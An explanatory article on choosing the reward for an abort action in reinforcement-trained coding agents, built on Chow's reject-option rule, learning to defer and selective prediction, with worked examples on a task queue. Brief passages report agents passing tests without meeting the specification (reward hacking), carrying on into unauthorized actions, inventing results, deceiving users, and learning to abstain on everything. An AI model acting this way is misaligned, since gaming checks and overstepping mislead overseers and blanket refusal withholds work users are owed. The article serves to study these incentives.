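# Setting the reward for an abort action in coding agents with reject-option and learning-to-defer theory

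## What an abort action is and why it needs a reward

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit them, run commands and finally submit a change to the code. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks, receives a number (the reward) for each try, and becomes more likely to repeat what received a higher reward. An abort action lets the agent end the task without submitting a solution, sometimes with a report to a human, and gives the agent a reward that the developer fixed beforehand. The size of that reward determines which tasks a reward-maximizing agent gives up on. Statisticians and engineers worked out the basic rule for classifiers that may decline to classify, decades before language models existed, and much of it applies to coding agents.

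### Training on tests

The usual training tasks are repairs to real programs. SWE-bench is the best-known collection of these tasks. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes each one as consisting of a bug report or request from a GitHub project, a snapshot of the project's code, a reference patch that resolves the issue, and an executable environment with tests.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from such training, describes how a single attempt works. The agent issues shell commands inside a container with no internet access, seeing the output of each before issuing the next, until it submits. The tests then run, and the attempt earns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the probability it gives to each possible next action given everything that has happened in the attempt so far.

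Most current methods sample several attempts at the same task and compare them. *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for repair agents, scores each attempt by its own reward minus the average reward of the other attempts in its group. If one of eight attempts solves the task, it scores 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the other seven scores 0 − 1/7, or about −0.14. The update makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and the actions in the others slightly less likely.

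### Why a pass-or-fail reward never favours stopping

Now give the agent an abort action and leave the rewards as they are. An abort submits nothing, passes no tests and earns 0. Write p for the solve probability, the true probability that the agent's honest attempt solves the task. The average reward of an attempt is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Since p cannot fall below 0, an attempt never scores worse than an abort, and it scores better if it has any chance of success. At p = 0.01, attempting is still the better policy, even though the agent will submit 99 bad patches for every good one.

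Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved the corresponding result for question answering. If a grader gives 0 both to wrong answers and to "I don't know", declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They count SWE-bench among the benchmarks with this property, because it gives a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty the same accuracy score. Their proof assumes that some response would get the point. A repair task may have no such response, in which case attempting and aborting tie at 0 and the agent still has no reason to abort. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar distinction between multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average, and open-ended tasks such as writing code, where an attempt beats declining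 only if the model has some idea of what to do.

If three of the seven unsuccessful attempts in the group of eight had been aborts, they would have received the same −0.14 as the four remaining failures. But an abort can never score 1, so training over many groups makes aborting less likely relative to attempting.

Early in the *SWE-Master* training runs, about 20% of attempts ran out of budget without submitting anything and earned 0, though roughly a quarter of those had already fixed the issue. *SWE-Master* then submitted whatever code was in the repository at the cutoff and gave half the usual reward if it passed. This is sensible under pass-or-fail scoring, because a failed submission scores no worse than no submission. It also trains the agent not to end a run without submitting anything.

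It is harder to establish how much of actual models' behaviour comes from this incentive. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave five models arithmetic puzzles that involved combining a handful of numbers to reach a target. Without an explicit invitation to refuse, the models almost never did, even on the largest puzzles, where one model got more than 65% wrong. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the 1-or-0 reward. But they tested finished models, whose training had many other ingredients, so the result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't rule out others. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They compared models before and after standard reinforcement training and found that it could cut refusals on unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%.

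Training that aims to teach agents to stop may still not reward stopping. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains tool-using agents partly on tasks where every route to completion is blocked. Its reward gives up to 0.3 for completing some of the required steps but has no positive term for a correct abstention, so any incentive to stop has to come from separate constraints on how the agent recovers from errors.

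### The abort action and its neighbours

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *Knowing When to Quit*, formally define the abort action. They add one symbol to the vocabulary from which a language model builds its output. When the model produces that symbol, the run ends immediately, a fallback such as a stronger model or a human engineer takes over, and the model receives a fixed reward above 0 and no higher than 1. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The fixed reward represents how useful the fallback is. Their experiments concern mathematical reasoning and toxicity, but the definition does not depend on those tasks. For a coding agent, the symbol becomes a tool call, like the one in the benchmark ImpasseBench that ends the run and files a ticket for a human.

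Researchers use several other words for declining a task, often interchangeably. The words mean different things, and the differences affect what reward the act should get.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, describes a model that can reject an input. The model pairs a predictor with a rejector and returns either the prediction or a special symbol meaning "rejected". The rejector may reject an input because the predictor is unreliable on similar inputs, or because the input is unlike anything in the training data. The model doesn't cover what happens to the input afterwards. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on settings where each rejection carries a constant penalty.

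In learning to defer, a framework from 2018, the system hands the case to a human expert instead of incurring a rejection penalty. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) therefore treats it as a generalization of learning to reject. The loss from declining depends on how well the expert does on that particular case, so a constant penalty can't represent it.

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstaining as refusing to answer a query, and includes partial forms such as saying "I can't answer that" and then guessing. Its grounds for abstaining are that the question may have no answer, the model may lack confidence, or the answer may do harm. Only the first two matter for the abort reward as the theory treats it, because a refusal on ethical grounds should not depend on the chance of success.

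When an agent reports a task as infeasible, it makes a claim that can be true or false. An agent can abort without making that claim, and it can also recognize an obstacle and carry on anyway. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found the latter in *Agentic Self-Awareness* when they gave an agent 64 terminal tasks with a built-in obstacle. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it abandoned only 26 of those through the proper action, for the right reason and without inventing a result.

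From here on, "abort action" means ending the run for a fixed reward. The same action can represent a rejection, a deferral, an abstention or an infeasibility report. This simplifies the mathematics but causes problems when one fixed reward has to suit all four.

### Impossible for anyone, or too hard for this agent

Chen and colleagues separate feasibility, which depends only on the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent. In their example, an agent is asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. No agent can do this honestly, so the task is infeasible and p is 0 for every agent. A difficult repair in an unfamiliar codebase can be feasible even if an agent fails at it, because a better agent might succeed, or the same agent might on a luckier run.

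The literature does not always distinguish tasks that are impossible for anyone from tasks that are too hard for a particular model. Guan and colleagues label a puzzle "unsolvable" when the model they are testing gets it right in no more than half of repeated tries, even if another solver could solve it. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes rewarding the model for honestly admitting that it could not complete certain tasks. The coding tasks included some that lacked necessary network or hardware access, which would stop anyone working in that environment, and some that were too large for the model. In tests of deception on coding tasks, the resulting model misled users 17% of the time, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so this reward may account for only part of the drop.

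On an infeasible task, an honest attempt earns 0, so any abort reward above 0 makes stopping the better choice, as long as the agent can't pass the tests dishonestly. On a task that is feasible but hard, aborting gives up a real chance of success, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the abort reward. The two cases also call for different fallbacks. A stronger model may well finish the hard repair, but it can't find the six records that never existed, so someone has to change that request.

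### What the agent knows about its chances

A developer can estimate a solve probability by running the agent on the same task repeatedly. *SWE-Master* uses between 3 and 12 runs per issue and measures difficulty by the share that succeed. This estimate is coarse. An agent with p = 0.1 fails all of 3 runs 73% of the time and all of 12 runs 28% of the time, so failing every run does not prove that the agent cannot solve the task.

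When the agent faces a task once, it has at best a success estimate, meaning its own estimate of p, which it may state as a number or only reveal through its behaviour. Rewarding aborts does not by itself make this estimate accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a scoring rule for factual questions, which gives the model an incentive to decline at the right moment but does not guarantee that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being correct.

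Success estimates can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between estimates and results. Kalai and colleagues explain it with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. Chen and colleagues measure it with the AUROC, a common metric that gives the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

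An example with ten tasks shows how the two can differ. Suppose three agents state different estimates before attempting the same ten tasks, then get identical results, solving four of the first five and one of the last five.

| | Actual success | Agent A states | Agent B states | Agent C states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1–5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| Tasks 6–10 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 20% | 50% | 60% |
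| Average gap between stated and actual | | 0 points | 0 points | 27.5 points |
| AUROC | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated because it estimates a 50% chance on every task and solves five of ten, but its estimates can't help it choose among them. Agent C ranks the tasks as well as Agent A but overstates its chances on all of them. If each agent aborts whenever its estimate is below 50%, Agent A drops the last five tasks, which avoids four failures but loses one success. Agent C drops nothing, because its lowest estimate is 60%. Raising the cutoff to 80% would make Agent C behave like Agent A. No cutoff can help Agent B, because its estimates are all the same.

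### A queue of repair tasks

The rest of this discussion uses the example of a queue of 1,000 repair tasks. The agent's probabilities of solving them are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so 100 tasks lie between 0 and 0.1, another 100 between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The agent may attempt or abort each task. Coverage is the share of tasks it attempts, and selective accuracy is the share of attempted tasks it solves.

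Success rates in real queues are less evenly spread. *SWE-Master* plots them over repeated runs and shows that the agent solved most issues either every time or never. On a queue like that, a modest change in the abort reward would alter few decisions, because few tasks sit in the middle. The even spread is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic easy and makes the effect of each change visible.

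With an abort reward of 0, the agent attempts all 1,000 tasks. Coverage is 100%, and it solves about 500, for a selective accuracy of 50%. Among the 200 tasks with p below 0.2, it solves about 20 and submits about 180 patches that do not work. Each failed patch uses computing time, and outside training an engineer may have to find out what is wrong with it. But abandoning all 200 tasks would lower the agent's total reward from 500 to 480, so the agent has no incentive to abort them.

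If the abort reward is 1, the opposite happens. An abort earns the same reward as a solved task, with no risk, so the best policy is to abandon the entire queue, including repairs that the agent would get right 99 times in 100. A developer who wants the agent to drop the hopeless tasks and keep the promising ones has to choose a reward somewhere in between.

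## How a fixed abort reward sets the threshold

When a solved task earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, the abort reward equals the chance of success below which the agent should abort. With an abort reward of 0.3, an agent maximizes its expected reward by abandoning every task it has less than a 30% chance of solving. Raising the abort reward to 0.6 raises that threshold to 60%. C. K. Chow derived the underlying rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and a little algebra extends it to an agent that repairs code.

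### Chow's rule for reading machines

Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Worn print and electrical noise distort the signal, so a machine can misread a 4 as a 9. In a 1957 paper, Chow let the machine reject a character, which would then go to another scan or a human inspector. In a second paper, in 1970, Chow worked out how many errors each extra rejection removes. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

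Suppose the machine knows, for each possible character, the probability that it is the one on the page, given the signal. A correct reading costs W_c, a rejection W_r and an error W_e, with W_c < W_r < W_e. If all errors cost the same, a machine that names a character should name the most probable one. Write m for that highest probability. The expected cost of naming the character is

m × W_c + (1 − m) × W_e,

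while a rejection costs W_r whatever the character turns out to be. Naming is therefore cheaper when

m × W_c + (1 − m) × W_e < W_r,

which rearranges to

m > (W_e − W_r) / (W_e − W_c).

The machine should reject every character that falls below this threshold. The total loss is the sum of the losses on individual characters, so choosing the option with the lower loss for each character also minimizes the total.

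Chow's 1970 paper simplifies the rule by setting the penalty for a correct reading to 0 and the penalty for an error to 1. This leaves only the penalty for a rejection, which Chow calls t. The machine rejects whenever m is below 1 − t, so a smaller t raises the threshold. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should read only the characters it is at least 90% sure of.

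The number of classes limits how much of this range matters. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a classifier with a rejection cost above 0.5 never rejects. With ten digits, the limit is 0.9. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual practice of keeping the rejection cost below 0.5 even with many classes, so the classifier always rejects when it has less than a 0.5 chance of being right.

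### From characters to repair tasks

The rule also applies to coding agents, which don't choose from a fixed list of classes. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives a more general form, in which a model rejects when the expected loss from predicting is at least the penalty for rejecting. For a repair task, the expected loss depends on the chance that the attempt fails.

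| Chow's reading machine | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| A printed character | A repair task |
| Naming the most probable character | Making an honest attempt and submitting it |
| Rejecting the character | Aborting the task |
| Highest class probability, m | Solve probability, p |
| Cost of a correct reading, W_c | Reward for success, s, with the sign reversed |
| Cost of an error, W_e | Reward for failure, f, with the sign reversed |
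| Cost of a rejection, W_r | Reward for an abort, a, with the sign reversed |

An attempt earns s with probability p and f otherwise. It beats an abort when

p × s + (1 − p) × f > a,

and, as long as success pays more than failure, this gives the general threshold:

p > (a − f) / (s − f).

If the reward is 10 for success, −5 for failure and 1 for an abort, the threshold is 6/15, or 0.4. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula reduces to p > r, where r is the abort reward. Chow's t, the cost of rejection, then equals 1 − r. Raising the abort reward therefore lowers t and produces more aborts, a relationship that is easy to get backwards.

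The threshold falls below 0 if the abort reward is lower than the reward for failure, so the agent attempts everything, and rises above 1 if the abort reward is higher than the reward for success, so the agent attempts nothing. In *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, Combes and Ferrie (2018) apply Chow's rule to telling quantum states apart. They point out that if rejecting carries no penalty, an experimenter can do equally well by rejecting every time without making a measurement. An abort reward of 1 likewise removes the penalty for rejecting.

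A repair task can have any solve probability p from 0 to 1, without the floor of 0.5 that applies in the two-class case, so even a small abort reward may change what the agent does. When p equals the threshold, aborting and attempting the repair have the same expected reward.

### Different scales, same threshold

Researchers often penalize failures instead of rewarding aborts. A common scale assigns +1 to success, −λ to failure and 0 to aborting. With these rewards, the general formula gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ).

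The two scales are equivalent. Add λ to all three rewards, and they become 1 + λ, 0 and λ. Divide them by 1 + λ, and they become 1, 0 and λ/(1 + λ), which is the abort-reward scale with

r = λ / (1 + λ), or equivalently λ = r / (1 − r).

Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the threshold. The added amount cancels out of both differences in the formula, and the multiplier cancels out of the ratio. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore makes the same choices after either change. The table gives four ways to set a threshold of 0.6.

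| Scale | Solved | Failed | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for aborting | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Penalty for failing | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Threshold subtracted from every reward | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Chow's costs (lower is better) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the third of these scales for factual questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) starts from the threshold it wants, t, and sets the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). This is the second scale again, with the penalty worked out from the threshold. (This t is a confidence threshold, whereas Chow's is a cost.)

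*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty scale to agents that answer questions by writing queries to a hospital database. Penalties of 1, 4 and 9 for a wrong answer give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 requires more than doubling the penalty, because each further increase in the penalty raises the threshold by less. A developer who looks only at the penalty may therefore misjudge how much changing it will affect behaviour.

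Designers can also set a threshold without meaning to. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the popular reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining fixes the threshold at 0.5. *TIAR* objects that this treats all questions as equally difficult, and proposes an abstention reward that rises to 1 when every attempt at a question fails and equals 0 when half succeed. The objection is doubtful as applied to the threshold, because Chow's rule already accounts for difficulty through p, and the threshold depends only on the rewards. At a success rate of one half, attempting and abstaining both still have an expected reward of 0 under *TIAR*'s proposal, so the break-even point hasn't moved. The proposal instead increases how much the model gains by abstaining on questions it always gets wrong.

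The equivalence holds for an agent that already has its best policy, but training may not find that policy. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites work in which agents trained by reinforcement learning with an abstention action learned to always abstain.

### The queue at two abort rewards

In the earlier queue of 1,000 repair tasks, where p is evenly spread, an abort reward of 0.3 leads the agent to abandon the 300 tasks with p below 0.3 and attempt the other 700. Their probabilities range from 0.3 to 1 and average 0.65, so it solves about 455. At an abort reward of 0.6, it attempts 400 tasks with an average probability of 0.8 and solves about 320.

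| Abort reward | Coverage | Solved | Failed | Aborted | Selective accuracy | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 455 | 245 | 300 | 65% | 0.545 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 320 | 80 | 600 | 80% | 0.68 |

Selective accuracy and mean reward both improve as the abort reward goes up, but the share of all tasks the agent solves falls from 50% to 45.5% and then to 32%. A developer who watches only the reward curve would conclude that the agent is improving even though it is solving fewer tasks.

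The extra reward comes from the aborts. At an abort reward of 0.3, solved tasks contribute 455 points and aborts contribute 90. At 0.6, solved tasks contribute 320 points and aborts contribute 360, more than half the total. An abort reward of 0.9 would raise the mean reward to 0.905, but the agent would solve only 95 tasks in 1,000.

The meaning of those points depends on where the abort reward came from. If each abort sends the task to an engineer whose work, after costs, is worth 0.6 of a solved task, then 680 points fairly measures what the whole system delivers, and attempting everything would lose 180 of them. If the developer picked 0.6 just to make the agent more cautious, the 360 points from aborts don't correspond to anything of value. Davidov and colleagues use the abort reward to represent the usefulness of the fallback, but they also let the developer tune it to control how often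 the model aborts. After such tuning, it may no longer reflect what the fallback is worth.

Changing the scale makes the problem plain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows that on its scale, where an abstention pays 0, the mean score is

coverage × (selective accuracy − threshold).

For the queue, this gives 0.5 with no abort reward, 0.245 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.08 at a threshold of 0.6. The agent makes the same decisions as before, but its score now falls as the threshold rises. Because the direction of the change depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, mean rewards at different thresholds are not comparable. A developer can use mean reward to compare two agents with the same abort reward, but needs the numbers of solved, failed and aborted tasks to compare different abort rewards.

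The formula also gives the best possible policy's margin over an agent that aborts everything. At an abort reward of 0.6, that agent would fix no bugs and still earn 600 points, only 80 fewer than the best policy.

With the payoffs held constant, a higher score can come with fewer correct results. Song and colleagues added a separate monitor to a database agent built on GPT-4o. The monitor reads the record of the agent's work, estimates the chance that the answer is correct and withholds the answer if that chance is too low. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the mean score rose from +0.08 to +0.24, and accuracy among the delivered answers rose from 54% to 69%. But the share of questions that received an answer fell from 84% to 55%, so the share of all questions answered correctly (coverage times accuracy) fell from about 45% to about 38%. The monitor is worth adding if a wrong answer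 does as much harm as a right one does good, as the penalty of 1 assumes, but a hospital that would catch most wrong answers anyway could be better off without it.

### The marginal task and the average task

An abort reward of 0.6 gives a selective accuracy of 80% on the queue. The 0.6 threshold applies to the marginal task, the least promising one the agent still attempts. The agent solves that task about 60% of the time, and attempting it is worth the same as aborting it. The other attempted tasks have better odds, which raises the average to 80%.

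Suppose a developer wants 80% of attempted repairs to work and sets the abort reward to 0.8. The agent then attempts only 200 tasks and solves 180 of them, for a selective accuracy of 90%. An abort reward of 0.6 would have met the target with 320 solved tasks. (Turning a target accuracy into an abort reward requires knowing how solve probabilities are distributed across the queue.)

The reverse mistake is to expect the added tasks to succeed as often as the average attempted task. If the developer lowers the abort reward from 0.6 to 0.5, the agent attempts 100 more tasks, with success probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6. It solves about 55% of these, compared with 80% of the first 400, so selective accuracy across all 500 drops to 75%.

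The gap between the marginal and average solve probabilities of attempted tasks depends on the queue. If half the tasks had a solve probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.95, any abort reward between those values would produce 50% coverage and 95% selective accuracy. There would be no gap, because the least promising attempted task would have the same solve probability as the average one. Some real queues may be closer to this, judging by *SWE-Master*'s repeated runs.

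### How many aborts it takes to avoid a failure

Chow's 1970 paper describes the exchange between errors and rejections as "seldom one for one", because a machine rejects some characters that it would have read correctly. The paper plots the share of all characters that the machine misreads, E, against the share it rejects, R, and proves that the slope is −t. For a small increase in rejections, each extra rejection therefore removes t errors on average. For the coding agent, E is the share of all tasks that end in a failed attempt, R is the share that the agent aborts, and the slope is −(1 − r).

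This is because any extra aborts come from tasks right at the threshold, which would have succeeded with probability r. On average, each extra abort therefore avoids 1 − r failures and gives up r successes.

In the queue, raising the abort reward from 0.30 to 0.31 makes the agent drop ten more tasks, with an average solve probability of 0.305. That avoids 6.95 failures and loses 3.05 successes. Going from 0.60 to 0.61 also drops ten tasks, but avoids only 3.95 failures and loses 6.05 successes. The first aborts, at the lowest rewards, lose few successes because almost all of those tasks would have failed anyway, but avoiding the last few failures means giving up many repairs that would have worked.

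One of Chow's examples has a curve with a sudden jump. Two classes of pattern overlap in a region that contains 37.5% of all patterns, and inside it the better guess is right two times in three. A machine that never rejects therefore makes errors on 12.5% of patterns. Once t drops below 1/3, the machine rejects the entire region and makes no errors, rejecting three patterns for every error it avoids. No fixed value of t gives a result in between. Similarly, if all the repair tasks in a queue had the same solve probability p, the agent would attempt all of them or none, depending on whether the abort reward was below or above p.

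Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from rejection rates, without identifying individual errors. This was useful in the 1960s because finding misread characters usually took human inspection, while a machine could count its own rejections. For the coding agent, the error rate at abort reward r is the area under the abort-rate curve from r to 1, minus (1 − r) times the abort rate at r. On the queue, the abort rate rises evenly from 60% to 100% as the abort reward goes from 0.6 to 1, so the area is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Subtracting 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 gives an error rate of 0.08, which matches the 80 failures in the table.

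This only works if the agent's probabilities are right. Chow suggested testing a designer's assumptions by comparing the calculated curve with the observed one. In a 1972 paper, Fukunaga and Kessell developed statistical tests based on this idea. They found that when designers estimate the underlying probability distributions from data, the error rate calculated from rejections is lower than the actual one. If tests found 200 failures where a coding agent's aborts implied 80, the developer would have good reason to distrust the agent's success estimates.

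### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's derivation assumes known probabilities. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, note that the probabilities are usually unknown in real problems, and cite work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were very inaccurate. A coding agent has only an estimate of its chance of success, and if that estimate is too high, the agent will attempt tasks that it should abort under the rule.

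The rule also assumes that an abort is worth the same on every task. Song and colleagues' scoring breaks this assumption, since it gives +1 for declining a question that the database can't answer and 0 for declining one that it can. If a question has probability ε of being unanswerable, declining is worth ε on average, and the threshold rises from λ/(1 + λ) to (λ + ε)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The correction hardly mattered in their data, because an earlier check had removed most of the unanswerable questions. It would matter more in a queue with many infeasible tasks, or one where the fallback handles some kinds of repair much better than others.

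The agent in the derivation has two choices, an honest attempt or an abort. Real agents can sometimes make the tests pass without doing what the specification asks. If that works 90% of the time and earns the full reward, it has a higher expected reward than an abort worth 0.6, however low p is.

This calculation also ignores how long an attempt takes. An agent that works on a repair for hours before failing earns the same 0 as one that fails in a minute. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes coding agents that carry on long after their attempts have stopped making progress, which wastes time and can lead to unauthorized actions. Chow's rule has no term for the wasted time or the unauthorized actions. Song and colleagues had an exact threshold for withholding a finished answer but none for stopping an agent partway through a question, because their score did not reward saving steps. They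 instead chose the stopping points by trial on a separate set of questions.

The derivation assumes that the agent maximizes its expected reward. A language model whose instructions give the reward for aborting as 0.6 may not compare the expected rewards of aborting and continuing, and a model trained on that reward may have learned some other behavior that scored well on its training tasks.

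## Choosing the reward from a target success rate or abort rate

Developers often know what success rate or abort rate they want, but not what reward to give an abort. A team may require that 90% of submitted patches work, or it may have enough engineers to take over at most 20% of its tasks. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, where it is hard to assign a penalty to the system handing control back to the driver.

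A developer who knows the solve probabilities can calculate the abort reward from the target. On the evenly spread queue of 1,000 tasks, the 90% target requires an abort reward of 0.8, and the 20% limit on aborts requires 0.2. Without those probabilities, the developer has to estimate the threshold from a sample of tasks, and the estimate holds only for that agent and that mix of tasks.

### The risk-coverage curve

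The theory of such targets is called selective prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One makes a prediction for every input. The other, the selection function g, gives the probability of accepting that prediction. Coverage is the average of g over all inputs, and selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs:

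selective risk = average of (loss × g) / coverage.

For a coding agent, g is 1 when the agent attempts the task and 0 when it aborts. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, the selective risk is 1 minus the selective accuracy.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If an agent attempts the most promising share c of the tasks in the queue, their solve probabilities range from 1 − c to 1, so it fails on a fraction c/2 of its attempts. The curve is a straight line that falls from 50% failures at full coverage towards 0% as coverage approaches zero. A target selective accuracy of A therefore requires an abort reward of 2A − 1, and a limit on the abort rate requires an abort reward equal to that limit.

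| Target | Abort reward | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20% of tasks aborted | 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 480 |
| At least 80% of attempts succeed | 0.6 | 40% | 80% | 320 |
| At least 90% of attempts succeed | 0.8 | 20% | 90% | 180 |
| At least 98% of attempts succeed | 0.96 | 4% | 98% | 39 |

This agent can't reach a 90% success rate with no more than 20% aborts, because when it attempts 80% of tasks, 40% of those attempts fail. A very strict success target may leave the agent almost nothing to attempt. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for some data distributions, a linear classifier can guarantee zero errors only by rejecting every input.

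Davidov and colleagues point out that varying the abort reward moves a model along this kind of trade-off. In their experiments on olympiad mathematics, the small language model Phi-3 solved 16% of problems when it never aborted. When it aborted 90% of the time, it solved 64% of the problems it attempted, or about 6% of all problems. The threshold rule implies that a higher abort reward gives higher selective accuracy, and in their results selective accuracy rose with the abort rate, although they write that a lower abort reward increases it.

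### The same rule for prices and targets

In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) compare three versions of the problem. A designer can assign a loss to rejection and minimize the total loss, cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or require a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. They prove that all three have an optimal solution of the same form, which accepts a case if its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects it if above. The versions differ only in how the designer calculates the threshold. Apart from ties, a developer with a target can therefore do as well with a fixed abort reward as with any other rule, provided the reward is set correctly.

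The 90% target shows why. When the queue is ranked by solve probability, the 100 most promising tasks produce about 5 failures, while a 10% failure rate allows 10, so the agent can also attempt riskier tasks. The next 100 tasks, with p between 0.8 and 0.9, produce about 15 failures. That brings the total to about 20 failures in 200 tasks, so the agent reaches the 10% limit at p = 0.8. Replacing any of these 200 tasks with a less promising one would push the failure rate over 10%.

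The quantity 1 − r can also be interpreted as a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable result improves as a constraint loosens. Under the 20% limit on aborts, the agent must attempt at least 800 of the 1,000 tasks and should fail on as few as possible. The multiplier is the number of failures that one more abort would avoid. This is the slope Chow derived, and it equals 0.8 here.

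With a cap on the failure rate, the multiplier determines the abort reward less directly. Write e for the highest failure rate allowed. Each attempt adds one task to coverage and uses up (1 − p) − e of the failure allowance. If the multiplier μ is the price of that allowance, a task is worth attempting when

1 − μ × (1 − p − e) > 0,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − e − 1/μ.

The right-hand side is the abort reward. On the queue with e = 0.1, a marginal task fails 20% of the time, so attempting it adds 0.1 more expected failures than the 0.1 allowed per attempted task. Allowing one extra failure would let the agent attempt ten more such tasks, so μ = 10 and the abort reward is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

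*On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) expresses the same relation in terms of the rejection cost, which equals the target failure rate plus a margin, here 1/μ. The margin is the difference between the marginal task's failure rate and the average failure rate, so two teams with the same 90% success target but different task queues may need different abort rewards.

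### Ties at the threshold

When many tasks have a solve probability exactly at the threshold, there may be no abort reward that reliably produces the best policy for a target success rate. Suppose 500 tasks have a solve probability of 0.95 and another 500 have 0.7. With an abort reward below 0.7, the agent attempts everything, for a selective accuracy of 82.5%. With a reward between 0.7 and 0.95, it attempts only the first 500 and solves 95% of them. The policy with the largest coverage that meets a 90% target attempts all 500 easier tasks and 125 of the harder ones, chosen at random. No abort reward reliably produces that policy, because at exactly 0.7 the agent earns the same expected reward whether it attempts none, a quarter or all of the harder tasks.

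Franc and colleagues handle this by adding an acceptance probability, here 25%, for cases at the threshold. Any value works if the developer sets the abort reward directly, but a target rate requires a specific one. Franc and Prusa consider the effect negligible in practice, since ties are rare when probabilities vary continuously. But ties are common when a developer estimates solve probabilities from repeated runs, because eight runs per task allow only nine possible estimates. The developer could then choose randomly, outside the agent, which tied tasks it should attempt, or accept lower coverage.

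### Picking the threshold from held-out tasks

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, finds a threshold without knowing the true probabilities. It needs a trained model, a confidence score for each case and a sample of cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. For a coding agent, the developer would switch off the abort action, run the agent on the sample, and record its success estimate before each attempt and the result afterwards. The developer also chooses a target failure rate and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee turns out to be false. With m tasks in the sample, the algorithm works as follows:

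1. Sort the tasks by success estimate.
2. Use the middle task's estimate as a trial threshold. Count the tasks at or above it, n, and the failures among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true failure rate at that threshold.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold next, and otherwise a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, for log₂ m rounds (rounded up).

The bound in the third step is the value of b that solves

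Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of rounds),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks from n. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate is b. Each round has its own risk of an unusually lucky sample, and dividing δ by the number of rounds keeps the total risk below δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true failure rate at the threshold the algorithm returns is no higher than its bound.

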